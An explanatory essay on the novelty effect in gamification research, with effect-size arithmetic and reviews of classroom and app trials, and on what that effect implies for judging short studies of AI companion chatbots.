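# The Novelty Effect in Gamification and What It Implies for Short Studies of AI Companions

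## Gamification, AI companions and the novelty effect

Gamification means adding game elements, such as points, badges, leaderboards or stories, to an activity that is not a game. Teachers use it to get students to do more homework, and the makers of fitness apps use it to get people to exercise. Researchers have worried for years that points and badges motivate people mainly while they are new, so that a two-week study overstates how well they work. Studies of AI companions may have the same problem. An AI companion is a chatbot that people design or use for friendship, romance or emotional support, and most studies of what these chatbots do for people have also lasted only days or weeks.

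*Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* (2022) describes a gamified introductory programming course at the Federal University of Amazonas in Brazil. Students solve programming problems on Codebench, a website that checks their solutions automatically. In 2016 the site had no game elements. From 2017 each student also had a character in a medieval fantasy world. A correct solution earned a random card that could make the character stronger or better armed, and high scores over a series of assignments earned a badge that brought a more powerful weapon. A leaderboard ranked the students, and the top three got a special reward. Students also had to cooperate, because they could kill a monster only after a certain share of the class had reached the end of the map. The assignments were ordinary homework, worth around 6% of the final grade.

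Most gamified systems are simpler. According to *Gamification tailored for novelty effect in distance learning during COVID-19*, a study of three Czech university courses, the most common combination is just points, badges and leaderboards.

### Who uses AI companions

*AI Companions*, the report of a Stanford workshop, describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category" (Linthicum, 2026). Some companies build chatbots specifically to be companions. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* lists Replika, Character.AI, Candy.AI and Nomi.AI. People also use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as companions, though their makers did not design them for it.

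Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what counts as use. The broadest recent American figure is 27% of adult internet users, from a May 2026 survey in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center. The center counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. These include romantic chat, company when lonely, and amusement, so someone who used a chatbot once for fun is counted. The center's director acknowledges that some of these people may be "fooling around with language models for the novelty of it".

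Of the 27%, two thirds had used AI to entertain themselves, 20% had turned to it when lonely, and 9% had used it for romantic chat. This means about 5% of American adults online had used AI out of loneliness, and between 2% and 3% had used it for romance. Around 8% consider their chatbot a friend. Even in this group, general assistants dominate, with 83% having used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% having used Character.AI.

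The figures are higher in surveys of younger people, with the same gap between trying a companion and being attached to one. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% of people aged 15 to 22 had used AI as a companion, in a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people that age in 16 countries. In an American and British survey described by Axios, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience using chatbots for companionship. Yet under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI, and no other age group had a higher rate.

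The tables that Rainie and Husser (2026) published with *The Rise of AI Companions* show that about two thirds of the center's companion users had been "interacting with AI" for a year or more. They may have used AI for practical tasks, such as spreadsheets, before they began talking to it about their feelings, so their use of it as a companion could be much more recent. Still, a trial of a week or a month covers only a small part of the time that many people spend with these systems.

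### How researchers measure an effect

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign people either to receive the treatment being studied or to join a control group, which goes without it or gets something else. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the treatment is the likely cause.

The treatment effect is the difference in outcomes, at a stated time, between people who get something and comparable people who do not. The time matters here because a companion's effect on loneliness after one week and its effect after six months are different quantities, and a one-week trial measures only the first.

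Researchers usually report the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores spread around the average. This lets them compare studies that used different questionnaires. Suppose scores on a loneliness questionnaire follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two thirds of people score within 10 points of the average. If the companion group finishes a trial 3 points less lonely than the control group, the effect size is 3/10, or 0.3 SD, and the average companion user is less lonely than about 62% of the control group. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

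When researchers can't assign students to groups at random, they can run a quasi-experiment. The game on Codebench did not exist in 2016, so the researchers in Brazil compared that year's students with those of 2017 and 2018, who had the game. But if the later students were keener for some unrelated reason, their keenness would look like an effect of the game.

### Where the idea of a novelty effect comes from

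A novelty effect is the part of a treatment effect that exists because the treatment is new, and that fades as the treatment becomes familiar. If a class gets tablets instead of textbooks, the pupils may work harder for a few weeks simply because tablets are more interesting than what they had before. A test at the end of those weeks would then show a real improvement, but the school couldn't count on it the next year.

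Gamification researchers trace the novelty effect to the education researcher Richard Clark, who was writing in 1983 about films, television and computers in teaching. Clark's main claim was that media are "mere vehicles that deliver instruction" and affect learning no more than a grocery truck affects nutrition, a line quoted in *Does Media Affect Learning* (Hastings and Tracey, 2005). Pupils who learned from computers often did better than pupils who didn't, which Clark explained partly by novelty. Pupils pay more attention to a new medium and so put in more effort, which raises their scores until they get used to it. Reviews of computer-based teaching in American secondary schools had found gains that shrank in this way.

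Robert Kozma disputed the sweeping claim in 1991 and 1994, arguing that certain media have attributes of their own that can affect learning. One can agree with Kozma and still accept that some of the early gains came from novelty.

Gamification researchers took up the idea in the 2000s and 2010s. The Czech course study describes two early findings. Farzan and colleagues reported in 2008 that employees contributed a lot to a gamified workplace network at first and then less. Koivisto and Hamari found in 2014 that the longer people had used a gamified exercise app, the less enjoyable, playful and useful they rated it.

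The decline in enthusiasm in these findings isn't enough to prove a novelty effect, because people also lose interest in exercise apps that have no badges. If interest falls just as fast without the game elements as with them, the gap between the two, which is the treatment effect, hasn't changed. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* makes this criticism of Koivisto and Hamari's study, which had no comparison group. To show that an effect fades, researchers need a control group and at least two measurements.

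Researchers also disagree about whether novelty is a problem. Raftopoulos argued in 2020 that designers should treat it as a feature of gamification and renew it by adding something new from time to time. On this view, the fading is real, but designers can avoid it if they are willing to keep redesigning.

### Engagement and wellbeing

Engagement is how much people use a product, measured in sessions, minutes or messages. Wellbeing is how people are doing, which researchers measure with questionnaires on topics such as loneliness, depression and life satisfaction. Questionnaires about how a person feels right after a conversation measure momentary relief, while those covering the past days or weeks measure something more lasting.

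High engagement can go with low wellbeing. Among 15-year-olds in 47 countries, those who spent more than seven hours a day on social media had much lower wellbeing than those who spent less than one, according to Deseret News (2026), which covered this year's World Happiness Report. In a sample of American college students in the same report, most wished the platforms did not exist but used them because others did. The World Happiness Report (2026) also finds lower wellbeing at very high rates of use for every internet activity it covers, including those that otherwise go with higher life satisfaction, such as communication and learning. These are correlations, and unhappiness may well lead teenagers to go online more.

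The same uncertainty applies to companions. Young people in the Gallup survey who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who didn't, but Gault notes that the survey cannot determine whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* describes a Stanford study of Character.AI users, which found that some people who opened up to chatbots felt worse for it.

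Wellbeing can also rise as engagement falls. Someone might talk to a chatbot every night for a month after a divorce, then make some friends, feel better and delete the app. A company that tracked only usage would record this as a failure.

When reading studies of companions, it is also important to distinguish enjoying a conversation from wanting to have another, because people can experience either with little or none of the other. Neither guarantees that they will still be using the companion months later, or that they will be better off if they are.

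### The argument from gamification to companions

The worry about short studies of companions comes down to an argument with four premises:

1. The effects of gamification fade over weeks.
2. A short study of a fading effect overstates the benefit.
3. AI companions lose their effect for the same reasons that gamification does.
4. Most studies of AI companions are short.

Therefore, the benefits that those studies report are probably overstated.

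Premise 4 is the easiest to check, since it only requires looking at how long the studies ran, and it isn't very controversial. Linthicum gives academics the job of producing longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time, and treats the net effect of companions as an open question.

Premise 2 is close to arithmetic, but it depends on what people take a study to show. Suppose a trial finds that people are less lonely after a week with an AI companion. Readers who conclude only that haven't overstated the result, but they would if they treated it as a forecast of the effect after a year.

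Premise 1, that the effects of gamification fade, is less well supported than one might expect from how often people repeat it. When Sailer and Homner pooled studies of gamified learning in 2019, they found no significant link between how long the gamification lasted and how much it changed behavior. Some effects also seem to dip and then partly recover as people learn to use a system, which researchers call a familiarisation effect. So the effects probably fade with some designs in some settings, but not with others.

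Premise 3, that companions lose their effect for the same reasons, is the most open to dispute. Unlike a badge, which is much the same the fiftieth time, a conversation can be about whatever happened that day. Gamification research gives some reason to think this difference matters. Van Roy and Zaman followed a gamified course in 2018 and did not find the usual early boost and later decline, and *Gamification tailored for novelty effect in distance learning during COVID-19* suggests that this was because the course introduced something new every week. A chatbot writes something new in every message, but the experience may still become familiar, since after a month a user may know pretty well how the chatbot will respond to a bad day at work.

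A second problem with premise 3 is that the two literatures often measure different things. The Brazilian study counted logins, minutes and attempts at homework, while the most important claims about companions concern loneliness and depression. Even if people tire of companions as they tire of badges, any benefit they got from them may last, as the divorced user shows.

If premise 3 is false, the reported benefits could still be too high for other reasons, such as unhappy users quitting before the final questionnaire, but the comparison with gamification would give no reason to think so. Short studies could even understate the benefit if companions are more like friendships than like badges and take a few months to do much good.

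## How a fading effect misleads a short study

As a formula, the treatment effect at time t is

E(t) = T(t) − C(t)

T(t) is the treatment group's average outcome at time t, and C(t) is the control group's. For loneliness, where a lower score is better, the effect is instead C(t) − T(t), so that a positive effect always means a benefit.

Time here means time since a person started using the product. Calendar dates don't measure this, because on any given date some users are new and others have had the product for months. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) gives this as the reason researchers can't calculate the size of a novelty effect from daily results alone.

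The result also depends on what the control group gets. In the Czech business courses described in *Gamification tailored for novelty effect in distance learning during COVID-19*, the control students got new practice tests, and students who got the same tests with a game added did no better. When both groups get something new, comparing them removes the part of the effect that any new thing would have had.

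Each outcome has its own effect over time, E(t). A companion's effect on how much people enjoy their evenings could disappear within a month while its effect on loneliness stayed the same, or the reverse.

### A simple model of fading

Suppose an effect starts at S and sinks towards a lasting level L. A simple formula for this is

E(t) = L + (S − L)e^(−t/k)

where e is about 2.718 and k, in weeks, sets the speed of fading. At the start t is zero, the exponential term equals 1, and the effect is S. As t grows, that term shrinks towards zero and leaves only L. The difference S − L is the novelty effect at the start. After k weeks about 37% of it is left, and after 3k weeks about 5%, so a small k means fast fading.

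Suppose a hypothetical companion reduces loneliness by S = 0.40 SD at first and by L = 0.05 SD in the long run, and the difference decays exponentially with a time constant of k = 3 weeks. The effect is 0.05 + 0.35 × 0.72, or about 0.30 SD, after one week, about 0.14 SD at week 4, and about 0.06 SD at week 12. The average effect over the first n weeks is L + (S − L)(k/n)(1 − e^(−n/k)), or about 0.24 SD over four weeks and 0.07 SD over a year.

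Some evidence suggests that people's behavior can follow a curve like this. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, followed Google users through ten changes to the advertising on the search page. After each change, users' willingness to click on ads moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, at the same speed each time. But the researchers found changes to the look of the page much harder to model, and loneliness may well be harder still. The formula can show what kind of mistake a short study can lead to, but it isn't a forecast for any real companion.

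### Right about the month, wrong about the year

A one-week trial of the invented companion would find an effect of about 0.30 SD. That is the right figure for a hospital that wants to keep patients company during a week's stay, but it is six times too high for someone deciding whether to recommend the companion for a year.

Google made a decision of this second kind about ads. Short experiments could suggest that more ads bring in more money. Hohnhold and colleagues ran studies that usually lasted about three months and found that users who saw too many poor ads became less willing to click on any. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, and the researchers report that this was good for both users and the business.

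The result of a four-week trial of the companion also depends on whether researchers report the effect in the final week (0.14 SD) or the average over the whole period (0.24 SD). When an effect is falling, the average is always higher than the latest value. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), a paper on online experiments at Microsoft, uses a running average of this kind.

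Whether four weeks is short depends on k, and slow fading is more likely to mislead researchers than fast fading. If the companion's novelty wore off with k = half a week, the effect would be down to 0.05 SD by week 4, and a four-week trial would measure the long-term effect correctly. With k = 20 weeks, the effect would still be 0.34 SD at week 4 and would look nearly constant, but a year after the start it would be about 0.08 SD.

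This may have happened in gamification research. Grangeia and colleagues found in 2019 that a game helped final-year medical students throughout a four-week course. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* suggests that the study may have ended too early to show a decline, although the design of the game could also explain why none appeared.

According to Sadeghi and colleagues, if the effect has levelled off before the experiment ends, its final level is a reasonable estimate of the long-term effect. If it is still rising or falling, the graph does not show what the long-term effect will be.

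The rule is hard to apply in a small trial. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on each estimate is about 0.20 SD, so a fall from 0.30 to 0.14 could easily be chance. In one of the Microsoft experiments, the range of plausible values for the first day overlapped the ranges for almost all later days, even though the researchers thought the effect was probably fading.

### Why falling scores don't establish a fading effect

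Suppose students in a gamified course spend 100 minutes on homework in week 2 and 70 minutes in week 10. It looks as if the game is losing its power. But whether it is depends on what students without the game did:

| Homework without the game, week 2 | Homework without the game, week 10 | Effect in week 2 | Effect in week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 minutes | 50 minutes | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
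| 80 minutes | 68 minutes | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 80 minutes | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 30 minutes |

The gamified students behave identically in all three rows, but the game's effect stays the same in the first, nearly vanishes in the second and grows in the third. Only the control group's figures can distinguish these cases. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* notes that Van Roy and Zaman's course study can't show whether the game's effect rose or fell, because it had no group without the game.

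Scores can fall for several reasons unrelated to the treatment, including the time of year. Students may log in to a homework site less when they have exams in other subjects, with or without badges. Seasonal changes can be larger than most treatment effects. In *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues asked American college students to keep diaries around a premedical science exam. Their morning anxiety fell by 1.00 SD from the day before the exam to the day after. If someone had given them a chatbot on the eve of the exam, the drop would have looked like the chatbot's effect.

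Use can also fall because of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. As *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains, the more extreme the first value, the larger the expected change at the next measurement. Suppose researchers pick out the people who talked to a companion most in the first week. Some of them usually talk for 20 minutes a day but talked for an hour a day that week because they had more free time. Their use will drop the following week, even if they like the companion as much as ever.

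People also answer questionnaires differently the first time. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues (2023), in *Bias in Self-Reports*, recruited people online and randomly chose half of them to take a survey a day before the rest. On the second day, everyone took it. Those taking it for the first time reported more anxiety (by 0.33 SD), more negative feeling in general (by 0.26 SD) and slightly more positive feeling (by 0.13 SD). Because the groups were chosen at random, the likely explanation is that people give higher ratings the first time they answer.

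In a study with no control group, this bias would make a companion look better at reducing anxiety than it is. It would also make any early boost to positive mood seem to wear off. But in 2021, Arslan and colleagues found no evidence of the bias in the daily diaries of more than 1,200 women.

The lack of a control group can also hide a fading effect, because people often join a trial when they feel bad, and many would have felt better later anyway. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* (Tong, Ho and colleagues, 2023) pooled the control groups of 107 trials of digital treatments for depression, with 11,803 people. Their symptoms fell by 0.36 SD within 8 weeks and by 0.81 SD between weeks 25 and 48. Some were getting ordinary care, but even people on waiting lists improved by 0.29 SD in the short term.

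Now suppose that people with depression used a companion with the same fading effect as the invented one, and that without it they would have improved as much as these control groups did. At week 8 they would be about 0.43 SD better than at the start, with 0.07 of that due to the companion. At week 48 they would be about 0.86 SD better, with 0.05 due to the companion. Researchers who looked only at these users would conclude that the companion's benefit had doubled.

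### When the effect itself shrinks

A control group measured at every time point accounts for the calendar, regression to the mean and first-time answers, provided they affect both groups equally. If E(t) still falls, at least the measured effect is shrinking, and novelty is one possible explanation.

One cause of a novelty effect is habituation, a weaker response to a stimulus after repeated exposure. People habituate to phone notifications, which they respond to at first and then learn to ignore. But habituation happens within a person, while a novelty effect is a difference between groups, and either can occur without the other. For example, someone may stop noticing a chatbot's jokes and still find it just as helpful on a bad day.

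Novelty effects can come from confusion as well as habituation. Sadeghi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Microsoft replaced the Outlook.com button on its news page with one for its Mail app. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, and clicks on the button next to it rose by 27%. The increase then shrank quickly over the following days. The researchers believe that people clicked because they were confused, and stopped once they learned what the button did. Microsoft ended the experiment early to avoid annoying its users. The extra clicks were engagement, but users didn't enjoy or benefit from them.

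An effect can also shrink because the control group catches up. Hulme, West and colleagues (2025), in *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, followed up English schoolchildren two years after a 20-week language programme. Right after the programme, the children who took it averaged 47.39 points on a language test, against 43.69 for the control group. Two years later, the control group had improved more, and the averages were 56.95 and 55.88. After matching children on their earlier scores, the researchers estimated the remaining effect at 0.22 SD, down from 0.33 in the original trial. They suggest that the control schools, which knew about these children's difficulties, may have given them extra help.

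The same could happen with companions. If lonely people in the control group join a choir or download a chatbot themselves, the gap between the groups will close even though the companion works as well as before.

The language programme had ended two years before the follow-up, so its fading differs from a product losing its appeal while people still use it. Effects often fade after a programme ends. A meta-analysis of a range of educational programmes, described in *Timing Matters*, found that about 45% of the immediate effect on cognitive skills remained after 6 to 12 months, and 18% after one to two years. A trial that takes the companion away after a week and tests people a month later measures this kind of persistence, not the effect of a month of use.

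A ceiling on the scale can make an effect appear to decline when it hasn't. If a wellbeing questionnaire stops at 10 and the companion group averages 9.5, that group's scores can barely rise, while the control group's still can. Hulme and colleagues had this problem with a 30-word reading test. By the follow-up, 39% of the children from the programme could read all 30 words, compared with 29% of the controls, so the test couldn't measure how much better some of them read.

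Attrition can push the result in either direction. If people who find a companion useless stop answering the questionnaires, those who remain make it look better than it is, which can hide a fading effect. If the people it helped most stop answering because they are busy with new friends, the measured effect falls though nobody has lost any benefit. A control group doesn't solve this when the two groups lose different kinds of people. *Effectiveness of digital interventions for eight mental disorders* found that dropout typically stayed below 20%, but for most disorders more people left the treatment group than the control group. For trials of therapeutic chatbots, *Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* cites an earlier review that found 19% of participants dropped out.

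Participants may also try to please the researchers. People in a companion trial usually know whether they got the companion, and they can guess what the researchers hope to find. A woman who feels no different after a week might politely report being a little less lonely. By week 6, she has answered the same questions many times and no longer adjusts her answers to be polite. If enough people do this, the trial will show a fading effect even though the companion had no effect on loneliness.

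Tired participants can produce the same pattern even if they have no wish to please, because careless answers blur the difference between the groups. *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (Stone, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in one week.

The time of year can distort the results of a controlled trial if the treatment works better at some times than at others. A companion might help students more over the winter holidays, when their friends are away, than in the middle of term. A trial that began in December would then show an effect that shrank by February, even if students hadn't tired of the companion. At Google, Hohnhold and colleagues found that even small changes of this kind could obscure the long-term effects they were looking for, and that they couldn't correct for these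 changes statistically.

### Effects that recover or grow

Some effects grow over time, unlike the fading effects discussed so far. Sadeghi and colleagues use the term "primacy" for engagement that grows as people adopt a new technology, and they warn that short experiments underestimate it. A person might need weeks to learn what a companion is good for, or to trust it with anything important.

The formula covers this case if S is lower than L. Suppose a second companion has no effect at first and a lasting effect of 0.40 SD, with k = 12 weeks. A third combines both processes. It has a novelty effect that starts at 0.40 SD and vanishes with k = 3, plus a familiarisation effect that builds up to 0.30 SD with k = 12. Its total effect dips to about 0.17 SD around week 7 and then recovers, roughly the U shape that the Brazilian programming courses showed. All three companions are invented, and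 the effects are in SD:

| Effect | Start | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fades | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Grows from zero | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.39 |
| Dips and recovers | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At week 4 the first two companions have similar effects, 0.14 and 0.11 SD. No trial of ordinary size could tell them apart from that measurement alone, yet after a year one is nearly eight times as effective as the other. A four-week trial also underestimates the third companion's long-term effect, while a one-week trial comes close to it only by coincidence.

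An effect may also stay constant, in which case a short study's estimate holds for any period, or it may change sign. If L is negative, a companion that helps in the first month does harm later, and a short trial gets even the direction of the later effect wrong.

The most common of these shapes probably varies by the kind of treatment. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder* sorted the effects of parent training by what happened after the training ended. Most effects held steady, but in comparisons with a control group, 10% faded and 3% were "sleeper effects", which appeared or grew later. Counting only changes within the treated families, 7% faded and 11% were sleepers, so leaving out the controls made late benefits look more common than fading.

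## What gamification trials found over weeks and months

Premise 1 of the argument is that the effects of gamification fade over weeks. One of the most detailed tests of it is the Brazilian study of programming courses. *Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* covers 756 students over a 14-week term, which the researchers divided into seven periods of two weeks. The control group from 2016 had 138 students, and 659 later students had the game. (Forty-one people were in both groups, presumably because they took the course twice.)

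The researchers took three measures from the site's logs: how many times students submitted a solution, right or wrong; how many minutes they actively spent in the site's code editor; and how many times they logged in. Over the whole term, the gamified students made 17.5% more attempts, spent about half as long again in the editor, and logged in 2.2 times as often. (The paper gives the last figure as "220% more", but its own averages, 64 logins against 29, make it about 120% more.)

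The effects changed a lot during the term. The table gives the effect size in each period and, in brackets, the difference between the two groups' averages:

| Weeks | Attempts | Minutes in the editor | Logins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.45 (+23) | 0.60 (+73) | 0.79 (+29) |
| 3–4 | 0.44 (+22) | 0.72 (+70) | 0.82 (+30) |
| 5–6 | 0.03 (−7) | 0.21 (+51) | 0.71 (+27) |
| 7–8 | 0.06 (−6) | 0.21 (+19) | 0.56 (+24) |
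| 9–10 | 0.10 (+3) | 0.12 (+19) | 0.78 (+42) |
| 11–12 | 0.24 (+6) | 0.20 (+26) | 0.78 (+43) |
| 13–14 | 0.33 (+5) | 0.20 (+13) | 0.75 (+44) |

These effect sizes are on a scale where 0.1 is small, 0.3 moderate and 0.5 large, not in standard deviations. The measure gives little weight to students with extreme values, so the effect sizes don't always rise and fall with the plain averages.

All three effect sizes fell after week 4. The effect on attempts nearly disappeared in weeks 5 and 6, then recovered to about three quarters of its original size. The effect on editor time fell by more than two thirds and barely recovered. The effect on logins fell by about a third by week 8, then recovered almost completely.

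The researchers attribute the fall to the novelty effect and the rise to a familiarisation effect, as students got to know the game. Nobody changed the game in the meantime, so new features can't explain the rise.

The game's effect on logins lasted longest, but logins probably matter least for learning, since a student can log in just to check the leaderboard. Time spent writing code is closer to what the teachers wanted, and most of the game's effect on it had disappeared by the middle of the term. A company that tracked only logins would have concluded that the game worked about as well in week 14 as in week 1.

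### How much of the U shape is real?

The U shape is clearest in the effect sizes. In the plain averages, only attempts show anything like it, and their recovery is small: the gamified students averaged 23 more attempts than the controls in the first two weeks, 7 fewer in weeks 5 and 6, and 5 more at the end. Their lead in editor time was smallest in the last two weeks, and their lead in logins grew. Effect sizes depend on how much students vary as well as on the gap between the groups, and attempts varied less among students late in the term, when everyone was making fewer.

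The sudden fall in the effect after week 4 is also odd, because the gamified students did more homework in weeks 5 and 6 than in the two weeks before, and students who had tired of a game would be expected to do less. Their attempts rose from 57 to 61 and their time in the editor from 126 to 185 minutes. The effect shrank because the control group's work rose much faster, from 35 to 68 attempts and from 56 to 134 minutes.

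The figures fit two explanations. These weeks may have brought a hard assignment or an exam, in which case the game may have made little difference because everybody had to work anyway. Or the novelty may have worn off, and the gamified students would otherwise have increased their work as much as the others did.

The control group came from an earlier year rather than the same term, so differences between years could have affected the comparison. If the 2016 course reached its first difficult topic a week before the later courses did, that alone could produce a dip. The teachers also changed from year to year, though the teaching plans and materials stayed similar. Codebench was itself new in 2016, so the control students may have had some novelty effect of their own. The researchers checked that the groups had the same share of women and that the small age difference explained less than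 1% of the variation in behavior, but these checks can't rule out differences in timing.

The researchers also excluded students who failed the course for poor attendance, 19.7% of the control group and 24.2% of the gamified group. This makes sense if the aim is to follow people for a whole term. But these students had probably lost interest, and excluding a larger share of them from the gamified group may make the game's effect look a bit more durable than it was.

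The researchers identified the U shape by looking at a graph. Their statistical tests show that the game's effect changed over time on all three measures, but they did not fit a curve, and they call the analysis exploratory. The recovery in attempts is probably more than chance, because the plausible ranges for the effect barely overlap. They were 0.00 to 0.19 in weeks 5 and 6 and 0.18 to 0.47 in the last two weeks. The rise in the effect on editor time, from 0.12 to 0.20, could easily be chance. The evidence that the effects fell is therefore better than the evidence that they recovered, but it isn't certain that fading novelty caused the fall.

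### Early gains that disappeared

Other controlled studies found that gamification helped at first and then helped less or not at all. In *Gamification in the classroom*, Sanchez, Langer and Kaur (2020) followed 473 university students who used online quizzes to prepare for three tests, spaced three to five weeks apart. Some students had ordinary multiple-choice quizzes, and others had quizzes with a progress bar, encouraging messages and the option to bet on their answers. The students with the gamified quizzes did better on the first test but not on the second or third.

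This is close to what a teacher would worry about, since the outcome is test scores rather than clicks. But Sanchez and colleagues expected the game to raise scores by getting students to do more quizzes, and the benefit on the first test didn't come about that way. Students who did more quizzes did score higher, but the game didn't get them to do more, so it is unclear what wore off. The game's effect may also have changed less than it seems, because a significant result on one test and a non-significant one on the next don't show that the two results differ.

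*Gamification suffers from the novelty effect but benefits from the familiarization effect* describes three controlled studies outside university classrooms:

- Mitchell and colleagues (2017) gave physically active adults a gamified app with adjustable difficulty, choices for the player and feedback. They measured motivation and behavior three times in four weeks. The effect shrank but was still positive at the end.
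- Mavletova (2015) had children fill in online questionnaires, some of which had a story, challenges and rewards. The game elements helped the first time. Two months later they no longer did, and on some measures they made things worse. For example, the children's answers were less consistent between the two occasions.
- Putz and colleagues (2020) gamified workshops on sustainable supply chains, which lasted about six hours. The participants with the game remembered more 20 minutes after the workshop, but after two weeks the advantage was roughly zero.

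Only Mitchell's study resembles the usual worry, in which people keep using something and gradually lose interest. The children in Mavletova's study played the game twice, for less than a day in total, so if the novelty was gone by the second time, it wore off after one session. In the study by Putz and colleagues, the second test came long after the workshop ended. People forgot what they had learned, which would happen even if the game had stayed just as exciting throughout.

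Effects can also change differently for different people. In an earlier six-week study of 19 software engineering students, some of the same Brazilian researchers found that game elements at first motivated students who were new to coding and put off those who weren't. By the end, the pattern had reversed. With 19 students this could well be chance, but if it is real, a class average would hide a fading effect in one group and a growing one in the other.

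### Keeping the game new

If engagement falls because novelty wears off, designers could keep adding new things. People usually cite *Overcoming the novelty effect in online gamified learning systems* (Tsay, Kofinas and colleagues, 2020) for this approach. It studied a two-term course in business communication and research at a British university. In the 2015–16 academic year, students had 14 compulsory online activities and 37 optional ones, with points, badges and a leaderboard for the optional ones. The number of activities students completed each week started high in both terms, fell gradually and rose again towards the end of term. In the first term, the drop was noticeable after week 4.

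The teachers then revised the system by removing unpopular activities, adding new ones and making the game's story clearer. In 2016–17, the drop almost disappeared. The redesign came between two academic years, not between two terms as the Brazilian researchers say, so different students used the two versions. The average student completed 8.1 of 14 compulsory activities in the first year and 12.8 of 16 in the second.

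But besides changing the game, the teachers began to send weekly messages reminding students of the activities, and told students that a good mark for engagement required completing at least 70% of the compulsory ones. The improvement was clear only for the compulsory activities. For the optional ones, which had the points and badges, the average completion rate rose from 23% to 29%, which could be due to chance. Tsay and colleagues acknowledge that the weekly messages may explain the improvement better than any other change to the system. When asked why they sometimes skipped compulsory activities, students most often said that they had work for other courses or that they forgot.

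The weekly figures also have no control group. The researchers did compare marks with those of 175 students who took the course before it had a game. The average mark was 58.7 before the game, 62.7 in the first gamified year and 61.5 in the second. So the second year's version, which supposedly overcame the novelty effect, did not produce better marks than the first.

The Czech researchers tried to keep their game fresh over a 12-week term by regularly adding new challenges. *Gamification tailored for novelty effect in distance learning during COVID-19* reports that in the business courses, students with the game initially earned more points on practice tests than students who had only the tests, but this lead shrank and eventually reversed. In a third course, on information technology, the researchers redesigned all the coursework around the game. Students there opened new course materials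 after about 1.7 days, compared with 4.2 days for students in the ordinary version, and this difference lasted all term. They also did somewhat better in the course. The researchers found no U shape and suggest that their constant additions may have kept students from getting to know the game.

These results come from the first months of the pandemic, when many students had other things to think about. The researchers also excluded the 121 of 274 students who had not engaged with the tests or the game, so the analysis can't show how the game affects a whole class, including students it never much appealed to. Still, the effect lasted in the courses where the game was part of the normal coursework and not in those where it was attached to something extra, which makes it doubtful that a stream of new features is enough to keep an effect going.

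### A harm that took time to emerge

Researchers often cite *Assessing the effects of gamification in the classroom* (2015), by Hanus and Fox, as evidence of a novelty effect. It compares two communication courses, one with badges, coins and a leaderboard, over a 16-week semester. According to the Brazilian researchers' summary, the two courses did not differ significantly at the first measurement. At the later ones, students in the gamified course were less motivated and less satisfied, and felt less empowered, than students in the other course. Tsay and colleagues add that the gamified course's students scored lower on the final exam.

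The game seems to have had no effect at first and a harmful one later, so in the formula used earlier, S is about zero and L is negative. This is not a novelty effect, because there was no early benefit to lose. The measurements were weeks apart, so a brief benefit could have gone unrecorded, but the study provides no evidence of one. The study had only one course of each kind, so the difference may also be due to the teaching or the particular students.

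If the result is right, it is more worrying than a fading benefit, because a school that relied on a two-week trial of this game would have found no effect and missed the damage.

### When enjoyment falls and the effect remains

Koivisto and Hamari's study of the exercise app Fitocracy had no control group, so it can't establish whether the effects of gamification fade. A control group matters a lot for fitness products because people drop them quickly anyway. *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a ten-month field study of an activity tracker in which only 38% of participants continued after the first week.

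A newer study, *Higher-education students' perceptions of point-based gamification in a learning management system* (2023), also had no control group. Berglund and Jedel asked engineering students at a Swedish university about the points in an eight-week course. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 32 students who answered both times rated how motivating the points were at 3.39 in week 2 and 2.89 in week 8. Their rating of the points' value fell from 3.64 to 3.33.

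The fall may be a novelty effect, but Berglund and Jedel mention two other explanations. The students first answered before anyone had received points, so their first ratings were expectations, and the actual experience may have disappointed them. Students could also win a coffee cup by collecting enough points, and by the end some knew they couldn't get one. People also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a questionnaire.

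An effect on behavior may last even when people really do lose enthusiasm. He and colleagues tested an intervention that isn't gamification but could also be subject to a novelty effect. They used AI to put people's faces on videos of fitter people exercising, so that each person could watch an ideal version of themselves. For four weeks, participants did wall-sits and crunches every day until they could do no more. One group watched a short video of their fitter self before each exercise, and the control group got ordinary instructions.

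Interest and enjoyment in the video group rose sharply, peaked around days 5 to 7, and then declined towards the level of the control group. In interviews, people complained that the videos had become repetitive. Yet in the final week, the video group's improvement since the first day still exceeded the control group's by 31 percentage points for wall-sits and 28 for crunches. Both gaps were about 13 points larger than in the first week, though this increase could be due to chance.

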